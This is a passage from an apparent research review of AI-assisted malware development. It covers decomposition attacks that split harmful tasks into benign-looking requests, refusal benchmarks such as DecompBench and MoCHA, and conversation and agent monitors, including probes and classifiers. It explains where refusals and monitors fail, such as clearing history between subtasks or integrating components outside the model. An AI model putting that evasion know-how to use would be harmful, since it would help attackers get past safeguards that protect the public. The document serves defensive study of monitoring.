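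The Meta study also lacked a separate comparison group. Everyone spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with the search engine and a model. Any improvement could have come from practice, or from an easier second set of challenges. Assigning people at random to work with or without AI removes this problem. A biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), did this with 153 novices over eight weeks. They used computers supplied by the researchers, with email and messaging blocked.

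Even then, the comparison group may get help from AI, which would make the measured uplift too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, warns that participants may see AI-written text in search results or use a commercial model after hours.

The trial also needs enough participants. Suppose 40 novices work without AI and 40 with it, and 30% of the first group and 48% of the second finish. The difference is 18 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +39, so AI might have had no effect. The trial would need roughly 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

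A simple comparison of people with and without AI would still not settle where the help lies. Researchers could do that by also varying whether participants receive ready-made components, which gives four groups. The completion rates might look like this invented example:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants write their own components | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
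| Participants receive working components | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

Here AI helps mostly with the components, because it adds little once people have them. If the second row were 12% and 40% instead, the components would barely help people without AI, and AI would help mostly with putting them together.

The study should measure whether participants produce a finished program that runs reliably on machines they have not seen. Scoring each function separately would leave out integration, as the count in Sun and colleagues' abstract does. To test the third view, the study would also need people defending the target machines. Sperisen and colleagues call for active defenders in future cyber evaluations, but warn that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill.

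Safety is the hardest requirement, since a successful participant produces working malware. The researchers could use isolated machines and destroy the malware afterwards. They could instead ask participants for a harmless program of similar complexity, such as one that backs up files to a server and restores them. That would test whether participants can write the components and put them together at much lower risk, but not whether they can avoid detection.

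A harmless task would also trigger few refusals, so it would measure the model's usefulness more than the service's safeguards. The biology researchers removed the safeguards' effect more directly, by using models without safety classifiers. In the AISI-commissioned trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. A provider that wants to know how much its deployed service helps would keep the safeguards on.

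### When the pieces return to the model

If a user needs help integrating the components, a monitor may get another chance to detect the malware. To get a program debugged, the user has to show the model the failing code, and a fault between two components often involves both. Coding assistants make it more likely that the model receives both because, as Hughes and colleagues explain, they select relevant files and attach them to the user's request. Components that the user requested separately may then appear together, and a monitor can recognise the combination. A user who can integrate the components without help never has to show them to the model again.

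This is an inference from how debugging works. None of the studies above measured how often it happens, but the recorded cases offer a rough test.

| Case | Did the model see the pieces together? | What exposed the activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Russian-speaking operator | At least partly; the operator returned to the same code in several conversations | OpenAI does not say |
| Ransomware seller | Probably; Claude helped extend the product in stages | Anthropic does not say |
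| Developer with Windows expertise | Probably; the developer revised code with Claude repeatedly | Clio, Anthropic's automated tool for analysing usage |
| VoidLink | Probably; the assistant wrote almost the whole project | Malware samples and an open server directory |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Not necessarily; the operators' own software combined the results | Sustained activity |

The first four cases fit the inference, but published cases tend to leave out attackers who ask for a few ordinary components and do the rest alone. GTG-1002 also shows that integration can happen outside the model even when AI does most of the work. A defender therefore can't rely on attackers bringing the pieces back to the model to be combined.

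Even a provider that sees the components together may not notice the malware. Check Point discovered VoidLink through malware samples, and does not report that the model's provider intervened. After the ransomware case, Anthropic introduced new methods for detecting when users upload, modify or generate malware. Checking uploads and modifications is sensible because it covers code that a user wrote elsewhere or obtained in an earlier session. Anthropic has not published how much malware these methods catch.

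When a user brings an assembled program back to the model, its combination of functions is stronger evidence of misuse than any one request, but a developer debugging a legitimate remote administration tool may show the model the same combination. Requests for help getting past security software have fewer innocent explanations, so a monitor could give them more weight, although professional security testers make them too.

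Recognizing malware at the debugging stage may also be too late. Samples of the Windows developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic thought the uploads, which came from three countries, might mean the malware was already in use. A monitor that sent such a session to a reviewer the next day could still lead to a ban, but too late to protect the malware's first victims.

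## What refusing one request at a time can and cannot catch

Current commercial models usually refuse direct requests for ransomware. This stops people who don't know how to proceed without a complete program, and it forces everyone else to disguise the request or split it up. Refusal works much less well against split requests, and better training or filtering can only partly fix that.

### How often models refuse direct requests

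Anthropic tests its models on malicious, dual-use and benign tasks inside Claude Code. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, includes one such test. According to the online summary *Claude Code*, the model refused 96.72% of the malicious tasks and succeeded on 92.75% of the dual-use and benign ones. The other 7.25% is best read as an upper limit on the share it wrongly refused, since it may include tasks that the model attempted and failed.

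The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer malicious tasks (80.94%) and succeeded on more of the other tasks (97.47%), although Anthropic tested it under slightly different conditions. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in Claude Code, where Sonnet 4.6's successor, Sonnet 5, refuses malicious requests much more reliably but also refuses more legitimate ones.

By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, helped with dual-use and benign security tasks more often than any other model compared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the result describes the model rather than the service. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the service sends most cybersecurity tasks to an earlier model, Claude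 Opus 4.8. For security requests, the classifier that chooses the model may therefore matter more than how readily Opus 5.5 refuses.

Such classifiers also stop legitimate work, but the published figures do not show how much. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and said its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses.

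Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the newest version, produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably added little protection. But "robust" here may mainly mean resistant to jailbreaks, in which case the claim is weak evidence about how the safeguards handle people who ask for ordinary components.

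Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests in Anthropic's general tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on the November 2025 model card, gives a refusal rate of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals were in three subjects, including cybersecurity.

### When an attacker and a legitimate user send the same request

A developer of backup software and a developer of ransomware may both ask for a function that encrypts every file in a folder. If their requests are identical, any rule based only on the request has to treat them the same way.

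Suppose that attackers and legitimate users send the same requests in the same proportions, and let *r(x)* be the probability that the monitor's rule refuses request *x*. The average of *r(x)* is then the same for both groups, so the rule's recall on the attackers' requests equals its false-positive rate on the matched benign requests. If it refuses 30% of the attackers' requests, it also refuses 30% of the benign ones. A better classifier or a different threshold can change that percentage, but it cannot separate the two groups, and the AUC remains 0.5. Sun and colleagues' conclusion about classifying single requests rests on this reasoning.

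The argument depends on the assumption that an attacker's requests match those of legitimate users. Real attackers may word their requests carelessly or paste in code that gives them away, and a good classifier can use these clues. Brown and colleagues' 2025 benchmark addresses how often this happens by measuring how detectable the individual prompts are.

A service can also refuse everyone, which makes sense for functions that few legitimate users need. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5 search source code for security flaws at every level of access, since developers do this routinely, but blocks the same search in compiled binaries (programs translated into machine instructions). The reason, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, is that people more commonly search binaries to mount attacks, though some have innocent reasons.

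Suppose ten attackers need both function X and function Y. Ten thousand legitimate users also ask for X, but only 20 ask for Y. Refusing all requests for Y stops the same ten attackers as refusing X, but turns away 20 legitimate users instead of 10,000. Per-request refusal can therefore stop some decomposition attacks, provided the attacker cannot write Y or get it elsewhere. It helps little when every function the attacker needs is as common in legitimate requests as file encryption.

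### The cost of limiting leaked information

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical version of this dilemma in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*. They consider an attacker who infers a forbidden answer from the model's permissible ones. They show that protecting against this attacker requires limiting how much the model's outputs reveal about the forbidden answer, and they prove that any defence that enforces this limit makes the model less useful.

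A simplified version shows where the cost comes from. Let *A* be the answer to the forbidden question, *U* the information that a legitimate user wants, and *R* the model's response. The quantity *I(A; R)* measures, in bits, how much the response reduces uncertainty about *A*. If the service keeps it at or below a limit *ε*, then

*I(U; R)* ≤ *I(A; R)* + *I(U; R | A)* ≤ *ε* + *H(U | A)*

Here *H(U | A)* is the uncertainty about *U* that remains for someone who knows *A*. The legitimate user can therefore learn at most *ε* bits plus the part of *U* that the forbidden answer does not reveal. Suppose the user needs 10 bits, and knowing the forbidden answer would supply 8 of them. With a limit of 1 bit, the response can give the user at most 3 of the 10. If *U* and *A* had nothing in common, the limit would not reduce what this user could learn.

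The limit applies to a response no matter who receives it, so everyone with a question close to the forbidden subject gets a less useful answer. The limit must also cover all the answers an attacker collects, because checking each answer separately does not guarantee that the total stays within the limit. For example, if someone splits a secret number into two random parts, each part alone can reveal nothing about the number even though the two together determine it.

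This framework fits dangerous knowledge better than malware components. An experienced programmer who asks for file encryption may learn nothing new and still save an afternoon's work. The Russian-speaking operator OpenAI described may have benefited in this way. Counting the functions a user receives, as Sun and colleagues do, would measure that saving, but a limit on information would miss it.

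### DecompBench and the effect of splitting a task

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured how current models respond when a harmful task is split into smaller requests. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 tasks for AI agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage, messaging and a code repository. Kothamasu and colleagues designed these tasks to divide naturally. Earlier benchmarks split existing harmful tasks, which can leave a piece that still looks harmful or that no real attacker would request.

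The researchers catalogued 335 actions that an agent could take in the simulated company, each neutral in itself. They then wrote 101 task templates by hand. Each template is a graph that shows which steps depend on the results of others, so no single step can complete the task. Software filled the templates with actions from the catalogue, discarded duplicates and used a model to reject implausible combinations. The researchers checked all the resulting tasks themselves. Finally, GPT-4o divided each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

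To check that the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 1,522 to three guard models, which are trained to label unsafe text. They presented each subtask separately, without the overall task, and the models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them benign. One person also labelled a random sample of 150 and agreed with the three models on 94.7%, 98.7% and 97.3% of it.

The high agreement is less informative than it looks, because nearly every item is benign and a guard model that labelled everything benign would also agree with a person most of the time. The remaining 3% or so amounts to about 46 subtasks. If each belonged to a different task, 18% of the tasks would contain a part that a guard model might block. Some DecompBench tasks may therefore not meet the strict definition of a decomposition attack, which requires that the service allow every part. The guard models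 also read only the instructions. A monitor that could see which files an agent opened and what it changed would have more evidence.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave seven models each task in two forms. In one, the model received the whole task in a single request. In the other, it received the subtasks in order, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each one to imitate an attacker who uses different accounts. Changes to the simulated company's systems remained in place, so later subtasks could build on earlier ones. A task counted as completed only if it passed every check, most of which were automatic tests for a specific change, such as a new row in a database. Refusing any subtask counted as refusing the task.

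| Model | Whole task refused | Whole task completed | Split task refused | Split task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

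Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models in the test, refused split tasks most often and completed fewer of them than the smaller models from the same companies. Better safeguards explain only part of the lower completion rates. Of the 253 split tasks, Opus 5 completed 108, refused 37, and failed the other 108 through mistakes. After reading records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attribute both models' lower completion rates to overthinking. A later model that made fewer mistakes could complete more of the harmful tasks even if it refused just as often.

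No agent fully completed a task after refusing part of it. This result may overstate how much protection refusals provide, because the experiment did not let the attacker reword the refused subtask or take it to another provider.

As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small model with its safety training removed. It completed none of them despite never refusing, so the tasks were too hard for a weak model working alone. The researchers did not test it on the split versions, and a weak model might manage many of the simpler subtasks. The results therefore do not show how much of the attackers' success came from having a strong model.

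DecompBench is also only indirect evidence about malware. Nearly half of its tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime, and only five of the 101 templates concern attacks through code or the software supply chain. The agents' work accumulated in the company's systems, whereas a person who collects malware components from a chat service would have to integrate them separately. DecompBench does not test that step.

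### MoCHA and training models to refuse

MoCHA, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers malicious code in 13 categories of harmful behaviour, including keyloggers, ransomware, backdoors and viruses that change their own code. About 3,600 of its examples are multi-turn conversations, and about 7,250 are single prompts.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the tests used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average refusal rates ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% among closed models and from 2.5% to 49.0% among open ones. Models refused familiar kinds of malware, such as ransomware and adware, more often than rarer kinds. They also refused less often in conversations than on single prompts, by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54.1 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model.

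Zhou and colleagues then trained nine open models further on MoCHA's examples. The models' average refusal rate across two test sets rose from 22.3% to 47.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did best, rising from 49.0% to 79.8%. One test set consisted entirely of logic bombs, programs that cause damage on a set date or after a set event. The researchers had left logic bombs out of the training examples, but Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate on them still rose from 38.0% to 71.0%. Adding only a safety instruction to the input worked less well, raising Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average to 56.3% and slightly lowering that of one Llama model.

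The training also improved refusal on four public datasets that the researchers had not used for training. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 19.7 percentage points across the four, and 32.4 points on one of them, MaliciousGPT. However, the individual results in their paper average to gains of 15.3 and 25.2 points. The reported figures match the nine models' total gain divided by seven instead of nine. The smaller gains are still substantial, but the four datasets contain only single prompts. The results therefore show that the models became better at refusing direct requests for malware, but do not show whether they became better at recognising a split request from another source.

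It is also unclear how many legitimate users the retrained models would refuse. The researchers tested usefulness on standard programming exercises, where average scores fell by at most 3.9 points and rose for one model. These exercises involve writing short general-purpose functions, so a model that had learned to refuse every request to encrypt files or read keystrokes could score nearly the same. A fair test would include benign requests matched to the malicious ones, preferably in equally long conversations.

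### Whether a model can infer intent from context

One reply to the indistinguishability argument is that a capable model should consider why someone is asking, just as a human programmer would become suspicious if a client's requests added up to a keylogger. The MoCHA results partly support this, because training helped models refuse conversations whose purpose becomes clearer as they continue. In Cisco Talos's logs, the person building a traffic-flooding tool also met objections once later messages revealed more.

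Progress on this ability has been uneven. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. More fundamentally, a model can only draw inferences from what it receives. Claude Opus 5 recognised the harm in nearly every DecompBench task when it saw the whole task, but refused only 14.6% of the split tasks, when it could not see the earlier requests.

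DecompBench does not show how much of that drop came from the missing history. Splitting a task also changed its wording, because GPT-4o wrote the subtasks to look like routine work. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the same subtasks again in one conversation. If refusals rose sharply, the missing history would be the main problem, and a service could recover much of the lost protection by showing the model more of the history. If refusals stayed low, the model would also need to get better at recognizing what a series of ordinary steps would produce together.

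Context that users supply about themselves is less dependable. An attacker can give the same explanation as a legitimate user, and the service then can't tell the two apart even with the explanation. This is why the false claims of permission in the Talos logs worked. Requiring an explanation would also inconvenience the many programmers who ask for a function without saying what it is for.

A service can avoid this problem by using evidence other than what the user writes. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. The service can then answer a request from a verified security team and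 block the same request from an unverified user, which no rule based on the request alone could do.

Verification suits specialised work such as testing systems for flaws, where a modest number of organisations have a strong reason to apply. It would be impractical for everyone who wants to encrypt files or have a program run when the computer starts. It also fails if an attacker steals a verified customer's API keys, as the French-speaking activist stole ordinary keys. For common functions, the service's best evidence may be the person's other requests, if it keeps them and can link them to that person.

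## Monitoring a whole conversation or agent session

A service can most easily compare a request with earlier ones in the same conversation. It already has this text because the model needs it to answer, so a monitor can use it without linking accounts or keeping old records. The monitor can then detect when the code from several ordinary requests begins to form malware. But most published experiments use conversations that become openly harmful, which are easier to detect than a decomposition attack whose requests stay ordinary throughout.

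### What the monitor does at each turn

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a function to a program. A conversation-level monitor deals with the request in four steps:

1. It collects the new material. This usually includes the user's message, and may include the model's answer, attached files, the tool calls that the agent proposes and the results they return.
2. It combines the new material with evidence from earlier turns.
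3. It gives the conversation a suspicion score.
4. The service compares the score with its thresholds, then answers normally, restricts the answer, refuses or calls in a reviewer.

The timing of a monitor's judgment affects what the service can still stop. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that reads only the user's messages and judges them before the model answers. They argue that once a model has produced harmful text, someone may already have seen or copied it, and that an agent's answer can trigger irreversible actions. But this detector misses any evidence that appears only in the answer.

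Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, let the model finish its answer and check it before the user receives it. This catches more, but the user has to wait. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, compromise by delivering the answer without that wait, judging it afterwards and raising the score for the next turn. They reason that a single partly helpful answer rarely completes an attack. That is plausible for gradual escalation, but in a decomposition attack an ordinary-looking answer may supply the last missing component, and the user then need not send another message.

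With agents, it also matters whether the monitor judges the conversation's subject or the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the full transcript and asked whether the tasks together served a harmful purpose. The AUC was 0.96 on decomposition attacks but only 0.52 on prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from an email or other material the agent reads. When they asked about the agent's current action instead, the AUC was 0.95 on decomposition and 0.985 on injection. Judging actions therefore looks like the better default for a coding agent, which reads a lot of text its user did not write.

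### Three ways to carry evidence forward

The most direct way for a monitor to remember a session is to reread the full transcript at every turn. This loses no information, but the total amount of text it processes grows quickly. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), a monitor that rereads everything after each of 50 turns processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens. A monitor that reads each turn once processes 50,000. A service can reduce the difference by reusing earlier computation.

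A longer transcript can also make some detectors less accurate. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models given either the whole conversation or only its last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation. Llama Guard 4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with five turns. When Sheta and colleagues compared attacks with real harmless conversations, their detector worked best on single messages. They think unrelated turns dilute the signal.

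Pramod and colleagues found the opposite with decomposed tasks. When judging the same actions, a monitor given only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, while one given the full transcript had an AUC of 0.95. The results may differ because a jailbreak conversation often contains at least one incriminating message, so older turns may only distract the detector, whereas the evidence of a decomposition attack lies in how the turns combine.

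A running summary keeps only what seems relevant. Pramod and colleagues tested a related design in which one model call picks out quotations from the transcript and a second call scores them. Its AUC on decomposition was also 0.95. It needs two calls per answer and, unlike a true running summary, doesn't reduce the amount of text to read, because it still rereads the transcript. For malware, the summary could list the functions that the model has supplied so far, which is close to how Sun and colleagues define the attack. However, the summary might omit a component that looks unimportant until the others arrive.

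The third form is a learned numerical state, which DeepContext uses. An encoder turns each user message into a list of numbers, *eₜ*. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, then updates its stored state:

*hₜ = RNN(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)*

The state stays at 2,048 numbers per layer however long the conversation gets. During training, the network learns which evidence to keep. The final classifier also receives the current message's numbers directly, so that earlier messages don't obscure a blatant request.

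| Memory | Cost and delay | Evidence it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Both grow with the conversation | Weak signs diluted by unrelated turns |
| Running summary | Fairly steady, but needs an extra model call | Details left out of the summary |
| Learned numerical state | Small and steady; 19 milliseconds per turn in DeepContext | Patterns unlike those in the training data |

A human reviewer can understand a transcript or a summary, but not a state stored as 2,048 numbers. A service that uses a numerical state would therefore still need to keep the text so that reviewers can check flags.

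### Catching a split task before it is complete

Yueh-Han Chen and co-authors (2025) introduced lightweight sequential monitors to detect decomposition attacks. After each new request, the monitor reads the requests so far and estimates whether they serve a harmful goal. As Pramod and colleagues describe the study, Chen and co-authors split harmful agent tasks into subtasks that seemed benign and had people check the subtasks. The researchers found that mixing in unrelated harmless subtasks made the attacks harder to recognise. They counted the monitor as successful if it raised an alarm at or before the subtask that made the goal achievable.

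Pramod and colleagues retested these monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests. The harmful series had three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's answers and simulated the results of its tool calls. When Gemma was also the monitor, it caught 94% of the attacks using the simplest of the original prompts, while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless sessions. A 10% false-positive limit is useful for comparing designs, but a large service could not review a tenth of its sessions.

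The retest also measured when alarms were raised. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to a harmful step and closes when it carries out the overall goal. An alarm is well timed if it comes within this window. In one example, the window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email, to message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The simplest sequential prompt produced a well-timed alarm in only 14% of attacks. The best design, which scored selected quotations, did so in 50%. Nearly all the other alarms came too early.

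A monitor can be working well despite these low figures, because an early alarm still prevents the harm and the false-positive rate already measures the burden on legitimate users. But a reviewer who opens a flagged session may find too little to confirm the suspicion. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no harm themselves, and that one conversation contained nothing harmful up to that point.

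Shen and colleagues define the right moment more strictly. Let *xₜ* be the conversation up to turn *t*, including the answer the model is about to give, and let *Suff(xₜ, g)* equal 1 if this material is enough to achieve a harmful goal *g*. The closure turn is then

*t\** = min {*t* : *Suff(xₜ, g)* = 1}

In the earlier example of a task that needs functions A, B and C, the closure turn is the one that delivers the third function. Blocking that turn leaves the attacker with only two. An alarm one turn later may help an investigator, but by then the attacker has all three functions.

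To train a monitor for this, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 16,000 conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker explored different lines of questioning, and an evaluator marked the closure turn in each successful attack. The researchers paired the attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the monitor, rewarding it for blocking at the closure turn and penalizing it for blocking too early, missing an attack or blocking a harmless conversation. The results are on their project page, *TurnGate* (2026).

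| Monitor | Attacks blocked at closure turn | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate, the trained monitor | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2 as a sequential monitor | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B as a sequential monitor | 8.3% | 8.6% | 83.1% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
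| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Teaching the monitor when to act clearly helped, since the same model trained on whole-conversation labels blocked much more, and usually too soon. But TurnGate still stopped 16.6% of the harmless conversations. Shen and colleagues call this over-refusal low, which is generous even though they chose difficult conversations. One of the harmless examples is a sociological discussion of drug trafficking, which shares vocabulary with an attack but does not ask for the same help. It would probably be harder to distinguish an attacker from a programmer who needs exactly the same function.

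Monitors may also flag sessions in which the model has already refused to do harm. Pramod and colleagues made versions of their harmful conversations in which the model refuses the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions. A reviewer doesn't need to stop such a session, although a provider might want to keep the refusal as evidence about the account.

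### Results from chat jailbreaks

Four employees of Highflame, a security vendor, wrote the DeepContext paper. They tested the system on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 86%, which implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Granite Guardian, a larger open model, caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless conversations. DeepContext took 4.24 turns on average to detect an attack.

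Parts of the comparison favour DeepContext. Albrethsen and colleagues trained it on other samples from three of the collections they used for testing. The attacks also had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the harmless conversations, so a detector could score better by treating long conversations as suspicious. The speed comparison is unreliable because the paper gives Granite Guardian's delay as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 in another.

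The choice of harmless conversations used for comparison can greatly change a detector's measured performance. Sheta and colleagues tested a detector that reached an AUC of 0.98 when they compared human-written jailbreaks with short, polished, model-generated conversations. When they instead used real user conversations similar in length to the attacks, the AUC fell to 0.76. A threshold chosen on the generated conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

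*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the answering model itself to assess the conversation before every reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as splitting up a task. It then scores an innocent and a harmful explanation of the user's behaviour separately, gives an overall risk score from 1 to 5, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Considering both explanations is meant to stop the model from refusing as soon as a sensitive topic comes up.

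Miah and colleagues attacked the model with seven automated methods, using 120 harmful goals. On average, the attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against TRACE, 31.4% against the next-best defence and 74.9% against the unprotected model. The model detected signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% at the seventh. It detected them in almost no harmless conversations. The extra reasoning averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations and 521 during attacks.

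TRACE also answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless prompts, about the same as the unprotected model. These were single prompts, so the result is only weak evidence of how TRACE would handle long, legitimate security conversations. A similar system refused many more harmless requests after training. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a Llama model to state a decision before each answer raised its average rate of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4%, but over-refusal rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. TRACE's training included conversations that move gradually towards sensitive but harmless requests, which may explain part of the difference.

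The DeepContext and TRACE experiments used chat. Some of DeepContext's harmless conversations included a model calling software functions, and its few false alarms included complex cases of this kind. Pramod and colleagues used simulated agent sessions, and Shen and colleagues used dialogues about cybersecurity. None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could recognise malware from separately requested pieces of code. MoCHA contains malicious coding conversations, but uses them to measure how often models refuse.

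### What Google and Anthropic have deployed

Google's published design uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that run on the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify the same prompt. This work informed the cyber-misuse probes that Google runs on Gemini.

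The probes that Kramár and colleagues describe read only the input, including earlier turns, and not the answer. They tested the probes on synthetic conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and become explicitly malicious, and on similar security conversations that never do. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
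|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The difference between the probe and Gemini on harmless security conversations may be due to chance. The percentages Kramár and colleagues report for this test fit a set of 61 conversations, which would mean the probe flagged seven and Gemini twelve. The missed-attack figures cover only attacks that escalate, so the probe would presumably miss more when the user never says anything malicious.

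Google can combine the two methods by having the probe classify clear cases and sending uncertain ones to the language model. With about 8% of prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide uncertainty. To set thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security request. These weights protect most users from false alarms but shift the errors onto people doing legitimate security work.

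Anthropic's constitutional classifiers originally used separate language models to read the traffic. Kramár and colleagues consider this effective but expensive, and they cite later work by Cunningham and co-authors, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that probes are a promising and cheaper way to detect misuse and jailbreaks. One probe from that work computes a running average of suspicion scores across the text and reports the highest average. In Google's tests, this design missed 5.4% of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4% of the harmless security conversations. These results do not measure Anthropic's system, because Google trained the probe on its own data and set the threshold using its own weighting.

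### Reviewing the program as it grows

A coding agent works in a repository, the collection of files that make up a program. A monitor can review these files as well as the requests, which gives it evidence, usually missing from chat, of how the components connect.

A text expander, for example, reads keystrokes and may also contact a server to check for updates, so a list of its functions looks much like a keylogger's. A monitor that can read the repository could check whether the recorded keystrokes ever reach the code that sends data out. If the program uses them only to replace abbreviations, the resemblance is superficial. A monitor could rarely learn this from the wording of separate requests.

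A monitor could run this review whenever the agent saves a change, and again before the agent runs or publishes the program. To limit computation, it could read only the changed code and the parts of the program that code connects to. The monitor can also read code from earlier sessions, since that code stays in the repository even if the service has not kept the earlier conversations. But the current user may not have written that code, so it is weaker evidence about the user than about the program.

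None of the experiments above tested this kind of review. The nearest evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who placed harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of code in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these requests. The probe they selected, which uses the highest average score over short stretches of text, missed only 3%. However, finding a harmful request surrounded by ordinary code is easier than recognising a harmful program when every request was ordinary.

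Technical language will also cause false alarms. The THRD monitor was oversensitive to single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a process (stop a running program). A monitor for coding agents needs testing on a lot of real programming work before a service relies on it.

Even a perfect review covers only what is in the repository. The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign used their own software to combine results from many sessions, so each session may have contained only part of the operation. The review also would not easily distinguish a legitimate remote administration product from a malicious one, because their functions connect in much the same way.

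### The same session from an attacker and an administrator

A simplified version of THRD's scoring rule shows how evidence builds up over a session. The score at turn *i* is

*Fᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 − (Rᵢ − 1)/4) × H*

*Rᵢ* is the risk of the current message alone, from 1 to 5. *H* is the evidence from earlier turns. In this invented example, *H* is 0 until the monitor flags the history as suspicious, and 1.5 from the next turn on. The multiplier shrinks as *Rᵢ* rises, so the history counts most when the current message looks harmless. The monitor adds 0.5 if *F* has not fallen over the last three turns. The service answers normally up to a score of 2.5, restricts its answer above that, and refuses above 4.

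Suppose the monitor judges the history suspicious after turn 3.

| Turn | What the user asks the program to do | Risk of message alone | Final score | Service's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report a computer's status to a server | 1 | 1.0 | Answers |
| 2 | Start with the computer | 1 | 1.0 | Answers |
| 3 | Carry out instructions from the server | 2 | 2.5 | Answers |
| 4 | Reconnect properly (the user asks for a bug fix) | 1 | 3.0 | Restricts its answer |
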